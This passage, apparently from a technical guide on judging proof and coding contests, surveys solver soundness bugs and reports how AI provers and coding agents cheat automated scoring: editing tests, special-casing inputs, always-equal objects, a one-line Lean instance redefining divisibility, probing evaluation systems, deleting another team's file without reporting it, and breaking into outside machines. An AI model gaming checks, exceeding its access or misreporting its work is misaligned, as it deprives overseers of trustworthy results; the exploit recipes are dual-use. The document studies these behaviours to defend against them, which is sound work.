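The verifiers produce these queries in more than one step. Dafny first translates the program into another language, Boogie (Tomb and Joshi, 2025, *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*). Verus uses two intermediate languages of its own, VIR and AIR, according to Philipp's *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), which describes an attempt to check every solver answer independently.

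A fault in either the translation or the solver can let an incorrect program pass. Suppose a contestant's function always returns x. The correct query is satisfiable, for example by x = 0 and y = 1, but a solver with a soundness bug might report "unsatisfiable". Or the translation might treat x and y as the same number, producing a different query that really is unsatisfiable.

Translation faults like this have occurred in real verifiers. *Sound State Encodings in Translational Separation Logic Verifiers (Extended Version)* (2026) traces reported soundness bugs in three verifiers to their causes. VerCors translated two integer types of different sizes into the same type, and Nagini failed to carry over changes to certain shared variables. Philipp knows of three bugs in the Verus version of 30 October 2026. Each lets an ordinary program "prove" a false postcondition without any escape hatch,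 even though Z3's answers are correct in all three cases.

Dafny also has to compile the verified program. Donaldson (2026) points out in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* that a compiler bug can silently produce wrong code that neither code review nor verification will catch.

### How researchers find wrong answers

Random testing, or fuzzing, runs a solver on many generated formulas. Crashes are easy to notice, but the tester has to know the right answer to recognise a wrong one.

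One way to test a solver is to change a formula without changing whether it is satisfiable. For example, the constraint x > 3 is satisfiable. If z is defined as x + y, then z - y > 3 is equivalent, so it must also be satisfiable. A solver that reports otherwise has a bug, which the tester can detect without a second solver.

Donaldson and colleagues used a similar idea on commercial tools that check whether two hardware designs are equivalent. They generated complicated designs that were equivalent to trivial ones by construction. When a tool wrongly reported that the two designs differed, its counterexample often contained the incorrect value it had computed for the complicated design. They could then often get the tool to "prove" that the design produced this value, so a bug that had only blocked correct proofs now led to a false one.

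*Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool* describes testing a verification tool on pairs of functions known to differ. The testers generate a random function, change it slightly, and run both versions to confirm that their results differ on some input. If the tool calls the two versions equivalent, it is wrong.

Another option is to compare solvers' answers. *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (2020) presents OpFuzz, which swaps operators in existing formulas, for instance < for ≥, and checks whether solvers disagree on the result. The researchers reported 1,092 bugs in a year of testing Z3 and CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5. The developers confirmed 819 distinct bugs, including 184 soundness bugs. Of the 819, 489 occurred with the solvers' default settings.

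Language models can extend such tests to new solver features. When a model writes formulas directly, about half are invalid, and running it for every test takes a lot of computation. *Once4All* (Sun, Yang and Zhou, 2025) instead has GPT-4 read the solvers' documentation once and write small programs that generate pieces of formulas. The tool inserts these pieces into formulas that have triggered bugs before, then compares the answers of Z3 and cvc5. If the answers differ, it tests the solution from the solver that answered "satisfiable" to determine which solver is wrong. When only one solver supports a feature, the tool compares versions of that solver, which can't reveal a bug that all of them share.

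Sun and colleagues tested solvers on about ten million formulas and reported 45 bugs. The developers confirmed 43 and had fixed 40 when the paper was written. Thirty-five of the 45 were crashes, six were wrong solutions and four were soundness bugs (three in Z3 and one in cvc5). Eleven of the bugs involved new or solver-specific features that earlier testing tools couldn't reach.

The drop from 184 soundness bugs to four doesn't show how much safer the solvers have become, because the campaigns differed in length and method. Donaldson notes that the number of bugs a test finds also depends on how thoroughly earlier testing has cleared the program of bugs. In 24-hour comparison runs, Sun and colleagues' tool mostly reached less than half of the solvers' code.

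The newest results, from November 2026, show that solvers still give wrong answers even with default settings. Philipp's project, in which AI agents wrote all the code, compared solvers with cvc5, with exhaustive search and with its own verified checkers. One bug is in Z3's support for finite sets. If B must be a subset of {0, 1, 2, 3} that contains 0, and the union of B with itself must have four elements, then B = {0, 1, 2, 3} is a solution, but Z3 returns "unsatisfiable". The project also found wrong "unsatisfiable" answers in Boolector, Bitwuzla and clasp, a solver for logic programs. Philipp reported the Z3 and clasp bugs on 18 November. Within three days, the clasp maintainers had fixed theirs and the Z3 maintainers had closed all three reports, two with fixes.

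Donaldson works on testing such tools but is "not fully sold" on how dangerous their bugs are. That doubt is reasonable for honest work, where a bug does harm only if the program is wrong in the particular way the bug hides. But a contestant who knows of a bug can write a program to exploit it.

### The misplaced check in cvc5

The company TBTL found a soundness bug in cvc5 while testing NAVe, its verifier for zero-knowledge programs. These programs let someone prove that they did a computation correctly without revealing its private data, and their uses include protecting digital money and identity checks. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes the bug and its repair.

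A zero-knowledge program becomes a set of equations over a finite field, in this case the whole numbers modulo a very large prime. For example, to require that a value w is a bit, the programmer includes the equation w(w - 1) = 0, whose only solutions are 0 and 1. The verifier adds the negation of the property to be proved and passes the result to cvc5. As with Dafny and Verus, an answer of "unsatisfiable" means that the property holds.

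Many of these programs split a number into bits, which produces sums such as b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂. cvc5's "split" solver has special methods for these bit sums. A sum of n bits can be at most 2ⁿ - 1, so if the solver knows that the sum equals 2ⁿ or more, it can report a contradiction. But this only works if the values really are bits, and the code tested the size of the sum before it had confirmed that. In simplified form, it did this:

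```
if the sum is at least 2^n: report a contradiction
if every value is a bit: work out more about the bits
```

TBTL reduced the failing case to a five-line query whose only constraint is 2w₀ + w₁ = 4. Nothing requires w₀ or w₁ to be a bit, and w₀ = 2 with w₁ = 0 is an obvious solution. The solver recognised the left side as a bit sum with two terms, found that 4 is at least 2², and answered "unsatisfiable". The repair moved six lines so that the size test runs only after the bit test:

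```
if every value is a bit:
    if the sum is at least 2^n: report a contradiction
    work out more about the bits
```

One of the split solver's original authors approved the change, and it became part of cvc5 on 27 February 2026.

NAVe and the open-source version of Picus, another verifier for zero-knowledge programs, both use the split solver, so either could have declared a flawed program safe. For example, if a programmer forgets the equations that force w₀ and w₁ to be bits, a cheat can choose w₀ = 2 and represent the number 4 with what should be two bits. A verifier should catch this mistake, but it would have found no attack because the solver assumed the missing equations. TBTL says this could happen in principle but names no real program that wrongly passed.

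Running cvc5's older finite-field solver on the same problem would probably have given the correct answer, because the faulty check was in the split solver's own code. The older solver is much slower on long bit sums, which is why the developers wrote the split solver.

### What a certificate leaves open

The program that checks certificates can have bugs too. Remove the third clause from the earlier example, so that only "x or y" and "not x, or y" remain. Both hold whenever y is true. Philipp's project found that lrat-check, a widely used checker, nevertheless accepts this certificate of unsatisfiability:

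```
3 0 0
```

The proof adds an empty clause and gives no hints. Someone had already reported the bug and proposed a fix. Another checker, drat-trim, treats a number with a leading zero as octal, so it reads -010 as -8. If a formula requires variable 8 to be true and variable 10 to be false, and the second requirement is written as -010, drat-trim finds a contradiction that doesn't exist.

Philipp's checkers have machine-checked correctness proofs and rejected all of these bad certificates. But at one stage the proof covered only the decision to accept or reject, not the message on the screen. A version with the two final commands swapped still passed verification, although it printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected. The project then extended the proof to cover the program's choice of message.

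A valid certificate can also belong to the wrong problem. Shah and colleagues' solver, Sundance, produces a proof with every "unsatisfiable" answer, but Philipp found that it misreads queries like this one:

```
(declare-const n Int)
(push 1)
(assert (< n 0))
(pop 1)
(assert (> n 5))
(check-sat)
```

Everything between `push` and `pop` is temporary, so only n > 5 should remain. Sundance ignores both commands, so it also keeps n < 0 and correctly proves that no number satisfies both conditions. A verified checker accepted a certificate of this kind. To prevent this, the checker has to read the original query itself and allow only the assumptions in force at the end.

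Even then, the certificate doesn't cover the translation from the contestant's program to the query. Philipp's project also checks the last step of Verus's translation, from AIR to SMT-LIB, for each query. The earlier steps from Rust to AIR, where the three Verus bugs mentioned above are, remain unchecked. SAT contests have the same gap when the organiser turns a puzzle into clauses. If a script for a timetable problem accidentally forbids every class on Monday, a solver may produce a valid proof that the clauses can't be satisfied even if a timetable exists.

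Some solver features don't produce complete certificates. When cvc5 uses a rule that its proof format doesn't yet support, it prints a "trust" step, which asserts a formula without justification. According to cvc5's *Proof format*, the checker Ethos then returns `incomplete` instead of `correct`, and a scoring script must not treat the two alike. Shah and colleagues note that Z3's proofs don't cover all of its features either. cvc5's *NEWS.md* reports better proof coverage in version 1.2.1, particularly for the features that remain available under `--safe-options`, which switches off experimental features, including finite fields. New features are riskier because they have had less testing and are less likely to come with a certificate.

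### Certificates, a second solver or disclosure

Certificates are the best choice for SAT contests. In Philipp's tests, a verified checker was as fast as the fastest unverified one on a single processor thread, and it handled certificates of up to 4.6 GB. The main drawbacks are storage and extra checking time. The organiser should use a verified checker and run it on the official formula, not on a copy that the solver has rewritten.

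For Dafny and Verus, certificates cost much more. Shah and colleagues measured how many queries from existing projects each solver could settle within 60 seconds:

| Solver | Produces proofs | Verus queries solved | Dafny queries solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 | no | 99.8% | 98.0% |
| Z3 | yes | 97.7% | 66.5% |
| cvc5 | yes | 95.3% | 69.8% |
| Sundance | yes | 90.2% | 73.7% |
| Alt-Ergo | no | 82.8% | 70.4% |

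The comparison favours Z3, because the projects' developers had already adjusted their programs until Z3 could verify them. Contestants will do the same with whatever solver the contest uses. Still, an organiser who switched on Z3's proofs would lose almost a third of the Dafny queries. Switching them on would also achieve nothing by itself, because program verifiers "do not check solver proofs", as Shah and colleagues put it.

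Philipp's project shows that full certification is possible for Verus. It certified all 3,726 queries from 20 programs, and this took about as long as the verification itself. But the programs were 17 examples and the project's own three checkers. An organiser would also need the project's modified version of Z3, and some queries, such as those that use strings, would still not be certified.

Cross-checking with a second solver requires less preparation, but many correct entries will fail it. If cvc5 had an independent 95.3% chance of solving each query, it would confirm every query in a 20-query Verus program only about 38% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because hard queries tend to occur in the same programs. Solvers are also unstable, and Donaldson notes that just renaming something in a program can make a working proof time out. A timeout is therefore very weak evidence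 that an entry is wrong. If the second solver finds a counterexample, the organiser should run the program on it.

Two solvers can also share a mistake. Boolector and Bitwuzla, which have developers in common, both handled the same SMT-LIB rule about local names incorrectly, so their agreement on a formula that depends on that rule would be weak evidence that the answer is right. A second solver cannot detect a translation fault either, because it receives the same query. AI may make separately written solvers easier to produce. *LLM2SMT* (2026) reports that a coding agent wrote a solver from scratch that handles nearly as many problems as Z3 and cvc5, though only for one kind of constraint. Certificates were the hardest part, and they still fail on some problems.

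Disclosure takes almost no effort. The organiser states which versions and settings of the verifier and solver decided the result, and that no one certified the solver's answers. If the organiser also publishes the queries, anyone can test them again after someone reports a new bug. But disclosure doesn't stop a false proof from winning, so it is enough on its own only when little is at stake.

For a Dafny or Verus contest with prizes, a workable compromise is to base the provisional results on Z3's answers, without requiring proofs, and examine only the leading entries more closely. The organiser can rerun those entries' queries with cvc5, demand certificates where a solver can produce them, and disclose which queries lack them. The organiser should also compile each leading program and run it on difficult inputs, because none of the other checks can expose a fault in the translation or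 the compiler.

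## Guarding the scoring against AI agents that cheat

A loophole in a judge does little harm until a contestant finds it. AI systems are good at finding loopholes, even when nobody asked them to, because developers train and select them by how many of their results get accepted. A coding agent also has more ways to cheat than a prover that only submits a file, since it can usually run commands and open the test files, and can sometimes search the internet.

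### Why training rewards a loophole

When developers train a prover by reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and each attempt earns 1 if the checker accepts it and 0 if not. A common method, GRPO, compares each reward with the average for that problem. Suppose one of eight attempts is a valid proof, one exploits a loophole and six fail. The average is 2/8, or 0.25, and both accepted attempts are 0.75 above it. Because the reward doesn't reflect why the checker accepted an attempt, training makes the exploit and the valid proof more likely by the same amount.

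An exploit has two advantages over a valid proof. When a problem is too hard for the model, the exploit may be the only attempt that scores, so training reinforces only the exploit. An exploit can also work on many more theorems than a valid proof, which usually settles just one. For example, an exploit that changes the meaning of addition works on every theorem with a plus sign in it.

AI researchers call it reward hacking when a model games the score that its developers train or test it on. When a proof assistant is used to score proofs, the reward comes from the whole judge, including the scripts that decide which statement the model had to prove. In at least one training run, those scripts were the weak point. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) describes rewards from a proof assistant as "perfectly accurate" and free of reward hacking, but that is close to true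 only for a sound kernel's verdict on a fixed statement.

### Nine tricks from one training run

The Chinese company Meituan trained a Lean prover with 560 billion parameters. Around the 80th step of reinforcement learning, the share of attempts that passed jumped. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) traces this to the scoring, which checked that the file compiled and that the target theorem's definition was unchanged, but let the model edit everything around the theorem.

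The team illustrates the resulting tricks with a 2025 Putnam problem about a non-empty set S of positive integers. Whenever n is in S, so is every positive divisor of 2025ⁿ - 15ⁿ. The contestant has to show that S contains all positive integers. A cheat can add one line above the theorem:

```
local instance : Dvd ℕ := ⟨fun _ _ => True⟩
```

This makes every natural number "divide" every other, so S contains everything and the proof is trivial, even though the theorem's text is exactly as the organiser wrote it. The proof that 1 + 0 = 0 uses the same trick, but this example comes from a list of things a model did in training.

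The team sorted the cheating into nine patterns. In the table, the last column gives the part of comparator that should stop each one.

| Pattern | How it works | What should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced theorem | A trivial theorem gets the official name | Comparison of statements |
| `#exit` | Lean stops reading before it reaches the official theorem | The theorem is missing |
| Added axiom | The file assumes something absurd, such as False | List of permitted axioms |
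| New syntax or metaprograms | Custom commands get around the normal processing | Kernel check and comparison |
| `unsafe` or `partial` | The theorem cites itself in its own proof | Kernel check |
| Global variable | A `variable` line adds a contradictory assumption | Comparison of statements |
| Redefined background notion | Powers, for instance, always equal 0 | Comparison of definitions |
| Local instance | Divisibility, for instance, is always true | Comparison of definitions |
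| Changed prerequisite | A definition supplied with the problem gets a new value | Comparison of definitions |

Meituan's own remedy was a detector that reads the source code. It turns the official problem and the submitted proof into syntax trees, which show how the parts of each file fit together, and looks for differences and forbidden components. The team put the detector into the reward and restarted training from step 80. They then had both versions of the model write proofs for 1,024 training problems:

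| Filters applied | Model trained with the loopholes | Model trained after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| The file compiles | 1,003 | 715 |
| The target theorem is also unchanged | 999 | 702 |
| The detector also finds no cheating | 286 | 499 |

The check on the target theorem removed only four of the first model's proofs, and the detector then removed 713 of the remaining 999. Some of the 713 may be valid proofs that used a forbidden feature, such as custom notation, so 713 isn't an exact count of false proofs. Under the old judge, the model's pass rate was almost 98%, but its real rate was probably nearer 28%. The repaired reward also produced a better prover, with 499 of the second model's proofs passing all the filters.

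The cheating continued after the repair. The detector still rejected 203 of the 702 proofs that the old filters would have passed. The restart began at about the step where the surge had appeared, so the model may already have learned some of the tricks.

A detector like this is fast enough for training, but someone has to think of each trick in advance. Comparator avoids this by examining the finished proof. Developers could run the detector on every attempt and comparator on a random sample, and treat any disagreement as a sign of a new trick.

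### What an axiom audit removed

A search program can also exploit a loophole without any further training. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Bodla and Yang (2026) built one that explores a tree of proof plans. A language model proposes four next steps at a time, writes complete Lean proofs for each, and rates how promising each step looks. A step's score is this rating plus the fraction of its proofs that compile without a detected `sorry`. The program makes more attempts on branches with high scores, so a bogus proof that passes this check leads to more attempts on its branch.

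The researchers ran three provers on four benchmarks with Lean 4.15.0. They then added `#print axioms` to every proof that had compiled and compiled it again. For DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on PutnamBench's 659 problems, some of the accepted proofs depended on `sorryAx`, the axiom that stands for a missing proof. These proofs were related to the `apply?` fault, which hides the usual warning, so the standard scan for `sorry` had missed them.

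| Method | Attempts per problem | Accepted at first | Removed by the audit | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

The false proofs distort comparisons as well as totals. Going from 32 independent attempts to 128 appeared to solve five more problems, but after the audit the gain was only one. Tree search still beats independent attempts after the audit, but its lead at 32 attempts is about half what it was.

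Bodla and Yang suggest only that tree search could multiply an exploit that the model already produces. They don't claim that search causes more cheating, and each PutnamBench figure comes from a single run. The audit found no such proofs from the other two provers, or from DeepSeek's prover on the other three benchmarks, including two on physics. A prover that produces no such proofs on one benchmark may therefore still produce them on another.

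The paper calls for "kernel-level" auditing, but its own audit removed a proof only if the proof depended on `sorryAx`. It would still have counted a proof that relied on an axiom the model had added, or one that used the fake divisibility above, which needs no extra axiom. The final figures of 9, 10, 16 and 25 are therefore upper limits on the number of valid proofs, though probably close ones for these models.

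### From banned words to comparator

In February 2026, a month before Meituan's results came out, Adomas Baliuka told the developer of a benchmark with 19 banned words that its checks would miss known ways of faking a Lean proof. In that discussion, which Hatfield had opened, Baliuka said they knew of no language model that had used such tricks to cheat on a benchmark, but expected it to happen, especially with reinforcement learning.

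In the same discussion, Johan Commelin recommended comparator, and Hatfield planned to add it to the next version. *FormalQualBench*, a set of Lean theorem statements at the level of mathematics PhD qualifying exams, also relies on comparator.

The benchmark's instructions require every proof to be checked with comparator and allow only Lean's three standard axioms. But they fix the tool at version 4.28.0 and leave the second kernel, nanoda, switched off. That version of Lean still has the bug behind the false Collatz disproof, so anyone running the benchmark now should use a newer version.

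### Four ways to cheat on a test

Coding contests often score a program by running tests on it. Suppose that the task is to write a function `total` that adds up a list, and the agent can see this test:

```
assert total([2, 3]) == 5
assert total([4]) == 4
```

An agent that can't or doesn't write the function properly has several ways to pass:

- **Editing the tests.** It deletes the lines or changes the expected values.
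- **Special-casing known inputs.** It writes a function that returns 5 for [2, 3], 4 for [4] and nothing useful otherwise.
- **Altering the scoring.** It changes the code that runs the tests, or makes `total` return an object that counts as equal to anything.
- **Reading hidden answers.** It finds the official solution in the project's version history, on the internet or in the judge's own files.

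AI agents have already cheated automated scoring in several ways. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-5 had to make one value equal two different strings. It wrapped the value in a new class whose equality test returns True for any string. Claude Sonnet 3.7 made a function count its calls and return a different value on the second one. The paper also cites a report by the evaluation group METR that OpenAI's o3 had replaced a time function to trick a scoring script.

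Reading the answers is harder to recognise, because the final program may be good. Endor Labs searches each agent's command record for signs that it viewed the version history or downloaded the official fix. It also flags any solution at least 90% similar to the official one. Similarity alone proves little, since a small bug may have only one sensible fix. In one flagged run, manual inspection showed that the agent had worked out the answer independently.

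### Measuring cheating with impossible tasks

Normally a passing test doesn't show how the agent passed it. Zhong and colleagues got around this by taking tasks from two established coding benchmarks and changing the tests to contradict the written description, so that no honest solution could pass. In the "one-off" version, a single expected value is wrong. For example, `total([4])` must return 5. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require the same call to return both 4 and 5. The instructions told the agent to follow the description, to stop if a test was wrong and not to modify the tests.

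One set has 103 hard programming puzzles and the other has 349 repairs to real software projects, each in one-off and conflicting versions. For the software repairs, the researchers discarded any altered test that either the official solution or an empty change could pass. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off software tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles. On the conflicting software tasks, o3 cheated 49% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 50%.

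These rates apply to tasks where honest work always fails, so they don't mean that half of GPT-5's passes on the ordinary benchmark were fake. The models cheated more often on tasks whose original versions were easy, so the cheating was not a last resort on the hardest problems. The researchers suspect that an agent has to understand a complicated project to cheat on it, just as it does to solve it honestly.

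The cheating methods varied by developer. On the conflicting software tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheating runs. GPT-5 and o3 divided theirs among editing the tests, special-casing, false comparisons and hidden counters, each of which accounted for more than 14%. A safeguard against one method can therefore look very effective with one model and nearly useless with another.

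### Newer models

The models in that study date from 2025. In December 2026, the AI security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which has scores for 20 newer models. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. The score is the average share of runs in which the agent cheated. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds figures for several models.

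| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The scenarios are ordinary office and software work, not proof contests, and Gray Swan counts a broad range of behavior as cheating. In one run that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and then finished without filing a report. An agent that does this might tamper with Lean proofs more often than it misbehaves here, or never, so the scores are a better guide to which models need watching than to how many contest entries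 will be fake.

Even a 0.8% cheating rate matters when a contestant makes many attempts and submits whatever passes. If each of 100 attempts had an independent 0.8% chance of cheating, the chance of at least one cheating attempt would be about 55%. On a problem the model can't solve honestly, that attempt could be the only one to pass.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found higher rates of cheating in tests of hacking skill, where a model has to find a hidden code within set limits. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, each model made 475 runs. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* treats these rates as lower bounds, because an automated monitor counted the attempts and may have missed some. The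 rates also include failed attempts, whereas ImpossibleBench counts only successful ones.

Zhong and colleagues concluded that stronger models generally cheat more. AISI found no such trend, and some of the most capable models have Gray Swan's lowest scores. AISI's explanation is that cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains a model, which fits all three sets of results better than capability does.

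### Protecting the tests

Making the test files read-only stops an agent from editing them. Zhong and colleagues also restored the original tests before scoring, in case an agent had changed them anyway. This worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests. Unlike hiding the tests, it did not reduce legitimate performance. But agents could still cheat through special-casing and false comparisons, which only require reading the tests.

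Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero. Most of the few remaining passes came from programs written to handle a wide range of possible tests, which is hardly cheating. But agents also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks, because visible tests show what the organiser wants. A contest can publish a few tests as examples and score entries on others. It should allow only a few scored submissions, because a contestant with unlimited attempts can gradually work out what the hidden tests require.

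Restoring the tests is one part of a clean rebuild, in which the judge copies only the contestant's source files to a fresh machine and supplies everything else itself. This removes a changed scoring script or altered clock, but it doesn't remove an object whose equality test always returns true, because that object is part of the submitted program. To stop it, the judge can run the program in a separate process, have it write its answer as plain text such as "4", which can't carry its own equality test, and do the comparison outside that process. Comparator's export to text gives Lean proofs a similar protection.

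None of these measures protects hidden answers that an agent can reach. AISI's models searched the internet for solutions, probed the evaluation software in case it leaked them, and attacked machines outside the task. InternetUA describes a more serious case from July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. The organiser should remove the project's later version history, switch off the network unless the task needs it, and keep the hidden tests on a machine that the agent can't contact.

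| Safeguard | Editing tests | Special-casing | Altering the scoring | Reading answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only tests | stops it | no effect | little effect | no effect |
| Clean rebuild | stops it | no effect | stops most of it | no effect |
| Answers compared as plain text | no effect | no effect | stops false comparisons | no effect |
| Hidden tests | stops it | stops most of it | makes it harder | only if the tests are out of reach |
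| No network or later history | no effect | no effect | no effect | stops most of it |

### A way to report an impossible task

Instructions can greatly change how often an agent cheats. On the conflicting puzzles, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% of the time when told to stop and explain any faulty test. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. Every version of the instructions banned changes to the tests, so the ban alone doesn't explain the drop. The effect was much weaker on the software tasks, where looser wording raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66%.

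Zhong and colleagues then let agents that found a fault in the task end the run by submitting a fixed phrase asking for human intervention. On the conflicting software tasks, this cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with only a small loss on the ordinary tasks. It helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Letting agents resubmit after seeing which tests had failed raised the average success rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised the cheating rate from 33% to 38%.

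Tasks can also be impossible by accident. AISI once misconfigured a task, making it impossible to solve, and the model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. Proof benchmarks contain many false statements, so provers will encounter impossible tasks there too. Meituan's instructions for its tree search allow the prover to answer "UNPROVABLE" and forbid it to invent false lemmas when a theorem can't be proved.

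An organiser who runs the agents, as in most benchmarks, can use all of these measures. In an open contest, the contestants write their own instructions, but the organiser can still accept reports of faulty problems and give some credit for correct ones. This gives contestants a small incentive to be honest and saves honest contestants time.

The idea behind ImpossibleBench also works for proofs. Before the launch, an organiser can add a few statements with known disproofs and have strong provers try to prove them. If the judge accepts a proof of one, the organiser has found a flaw in the judge before any prize money is at stake.

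### Monitors and human review

A language model can read an agent's record and look for cheating, but it misses a lot on complicated tasks. Zhong and colleagues tested two Claude models as monitors on runs in which they knew the agent had cheated. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the programming puzzles. On the software tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. In one missed case, an agent had to stop a program from using two outdated option names. The altered test still required one of those names, so the agent kept it and cited "backward compatibility", and the monitor accepted that reason.

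Language models are worse still at judging Lean proofs by reading them. Ulusan and colleagues made 250 pairs of a correct and an incorrect proof and showed models each pair in both orders. A model had to pick the correct proof both times, so random guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 59.8%, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B got 9.4%. Lean immediately rejects nearly all the incorrect proofs, so there is no reason to replace the checker with a language model.

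Asking the agent whether it cheated is unreliable too. AISI's models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, described it as wrong less than half the time, and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. AISI therefore has people read the transcripts for all its published capability results, and says that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated them. Reading transcripts takes time, and AISI warns that it may work less well as models improve.

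Human reviewers can also catch errors that filters aren't designed to detect. Hatfield's benchmark credited Gemini 3 Flash with solving an open problem in 178 seconds. Paul Lezeau read the file and saw that the theorem was a trivial bound already in the literature, wrongly labelled as open. The proof was valid, so a stricter checker would have passed it too.

A random sample of entries is good for estimating how common cheating is. If 5% of the entries cheat, a reviewer who reads 20 of them has a 64% chance of seeing at least one case, and one who reads 60 has a 95% chance. But a clean sample can't show that an unread entry is honest. With limited time, the organiser should read every entry in line for a prize, then every entry that a monitor flagged, and then a random sample of the rest.

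### Exploiting a reward and intending to cheat

A false proof is not by itself evidence that the model planned to deceive. Training would have strengthened the fake divisibility trick in Meituan's prover even if the model had first produced it by accident. The examples in the paper look more deliberate, and include an axiom named `cheat_axiom` and a comment about "secretly" changing the theorem. But the team presents them as demonstrations of each pattern, so they are poor evidence of what the model was trying to do.

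Breaking an explicit rule is stronger evidence, but it doesn't always show dishonesty. In one ImpossibleBench run, a test wrongly required that copying an object create a new version of a Python class. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed the requirement and correctly explained in a comment that the copy shares the same class. The benchmark rightly counts this as cheating because the agent disobeyed the ban on editing tests, but the agent also fixed a faulty test and was open about the change.

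GPT-5's class that compares equal to any string is harder to defend, since its only use is to satisfy the test. It suggests that the agent was trying to pass the test rather than do the task. It doesn't show whether the agent would have hidden this if asked.

The best evidence that models knowingly break the rules comes from AISI, which found cases where a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. But AISI does not necessarily use "cheating" to imply an intention to deceive, and thinks some models may have misunderstood what the rules allowed.

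The difference matters most to developers. InternetUA mentions research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that had learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways. A contest organiser can reject an invalid proof without knowing the model's intentions, but a developer who finds one has to ask what else the model learned from the same training.

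## Setting the rules and ruling on suspect wins

Suppose a charity offers $100,000 for a Lean proof of Legendre's conjecture, which says that for every positive whole number n there is a prime between n² and (n + 1)². For n = 3, the primes 11 and 13 lie between 9 and 16. Before anyone enters, the charity should decide what happens if its Lean statement of the conjecture contains a mistake, and who makes the final ruling if the automated judge accepts a suspect proof. After that, any ruling will determine whether someone gets $100,000.

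### Publishing the problem

The charity's first challenge file looks like this:

```
theorem legendre (n : ℕ) :
    ∃ p : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ n ^ 2 < p ∧ p < (n + 1) ^ 2 := sorry
```

The charity should publish the Lean statement together with the plain-English one and announce which counts if they differ. They already differ, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and there is no prime between 0 and 1.

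Readers are most likely to notice this in a short file. *erdos-unit-distance-comparator*, a package for rechecking a 2026 disproof of one of Erdős's conjectures, is a good model because readers need to audit only one file, which uses nothing outside Mathlib. Palomar, a public registry of Lean proofs that opened in August 2026, limits such files to 1,000 lines and restricts which libraries they can import.

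In the discussion of standards for claimed solutions that Rute opened, Timothy Chow thought it was easier to check that a Lean theorem matches the intended statement when that statement is a famous conjecture. An ordinary referee would struggle to do this for some lemma in a preprint, even with a helpful author. Chow also wanted people to specify which adversary they are guarding against, since a government with unlimited resources is a different problem from an AI model that exploits subtle bugs. For a $100,000 prize, the charity should expect at least the second.

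The rules also need to name the exact Lean version and Mathlib revision, the permitted axioms and the checkers. Each official file should have a published hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Listing the axioms also helps honest contestants. Boris Alexeev, for example, admitted in Rute's discussion that he had posted proofs without knowing they used `native_decide`.

People disagree about what contestants should submit. Elliot Glazer wanted each open problem as a single file that anyone can paste into Lean's online editor, so that both sides of an argument look at the same output. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's checklist for people who think they have proved something, says a standalone file is not enough because Lean has a new release every month and Mathlib changes daily. A contest can avoid this problem by supplying the whole project and letting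 contestants add only their proof. Lean's leaderboard works this way, according to its documentation, *Lean Eval*.

Contestants should also be able to run the official judge at home. The SAIR Foundation publishes the judging code it uses for official results, but the settings can differ. Official runs allow Lean 300 seconds per proof, while the checking script defaults to 120 when called directly, so a proof that needs 200 seconds would fail at home and pass officially.

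### Paying people to attack the judge

The charity holds a trial round before opening the contest. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) had a two-week warm-up in which the organisers could still change the data and interfaces, followed by a main phase of more than three months. In a proof contest, the trial should include a theorem that nobody can prove honestly.

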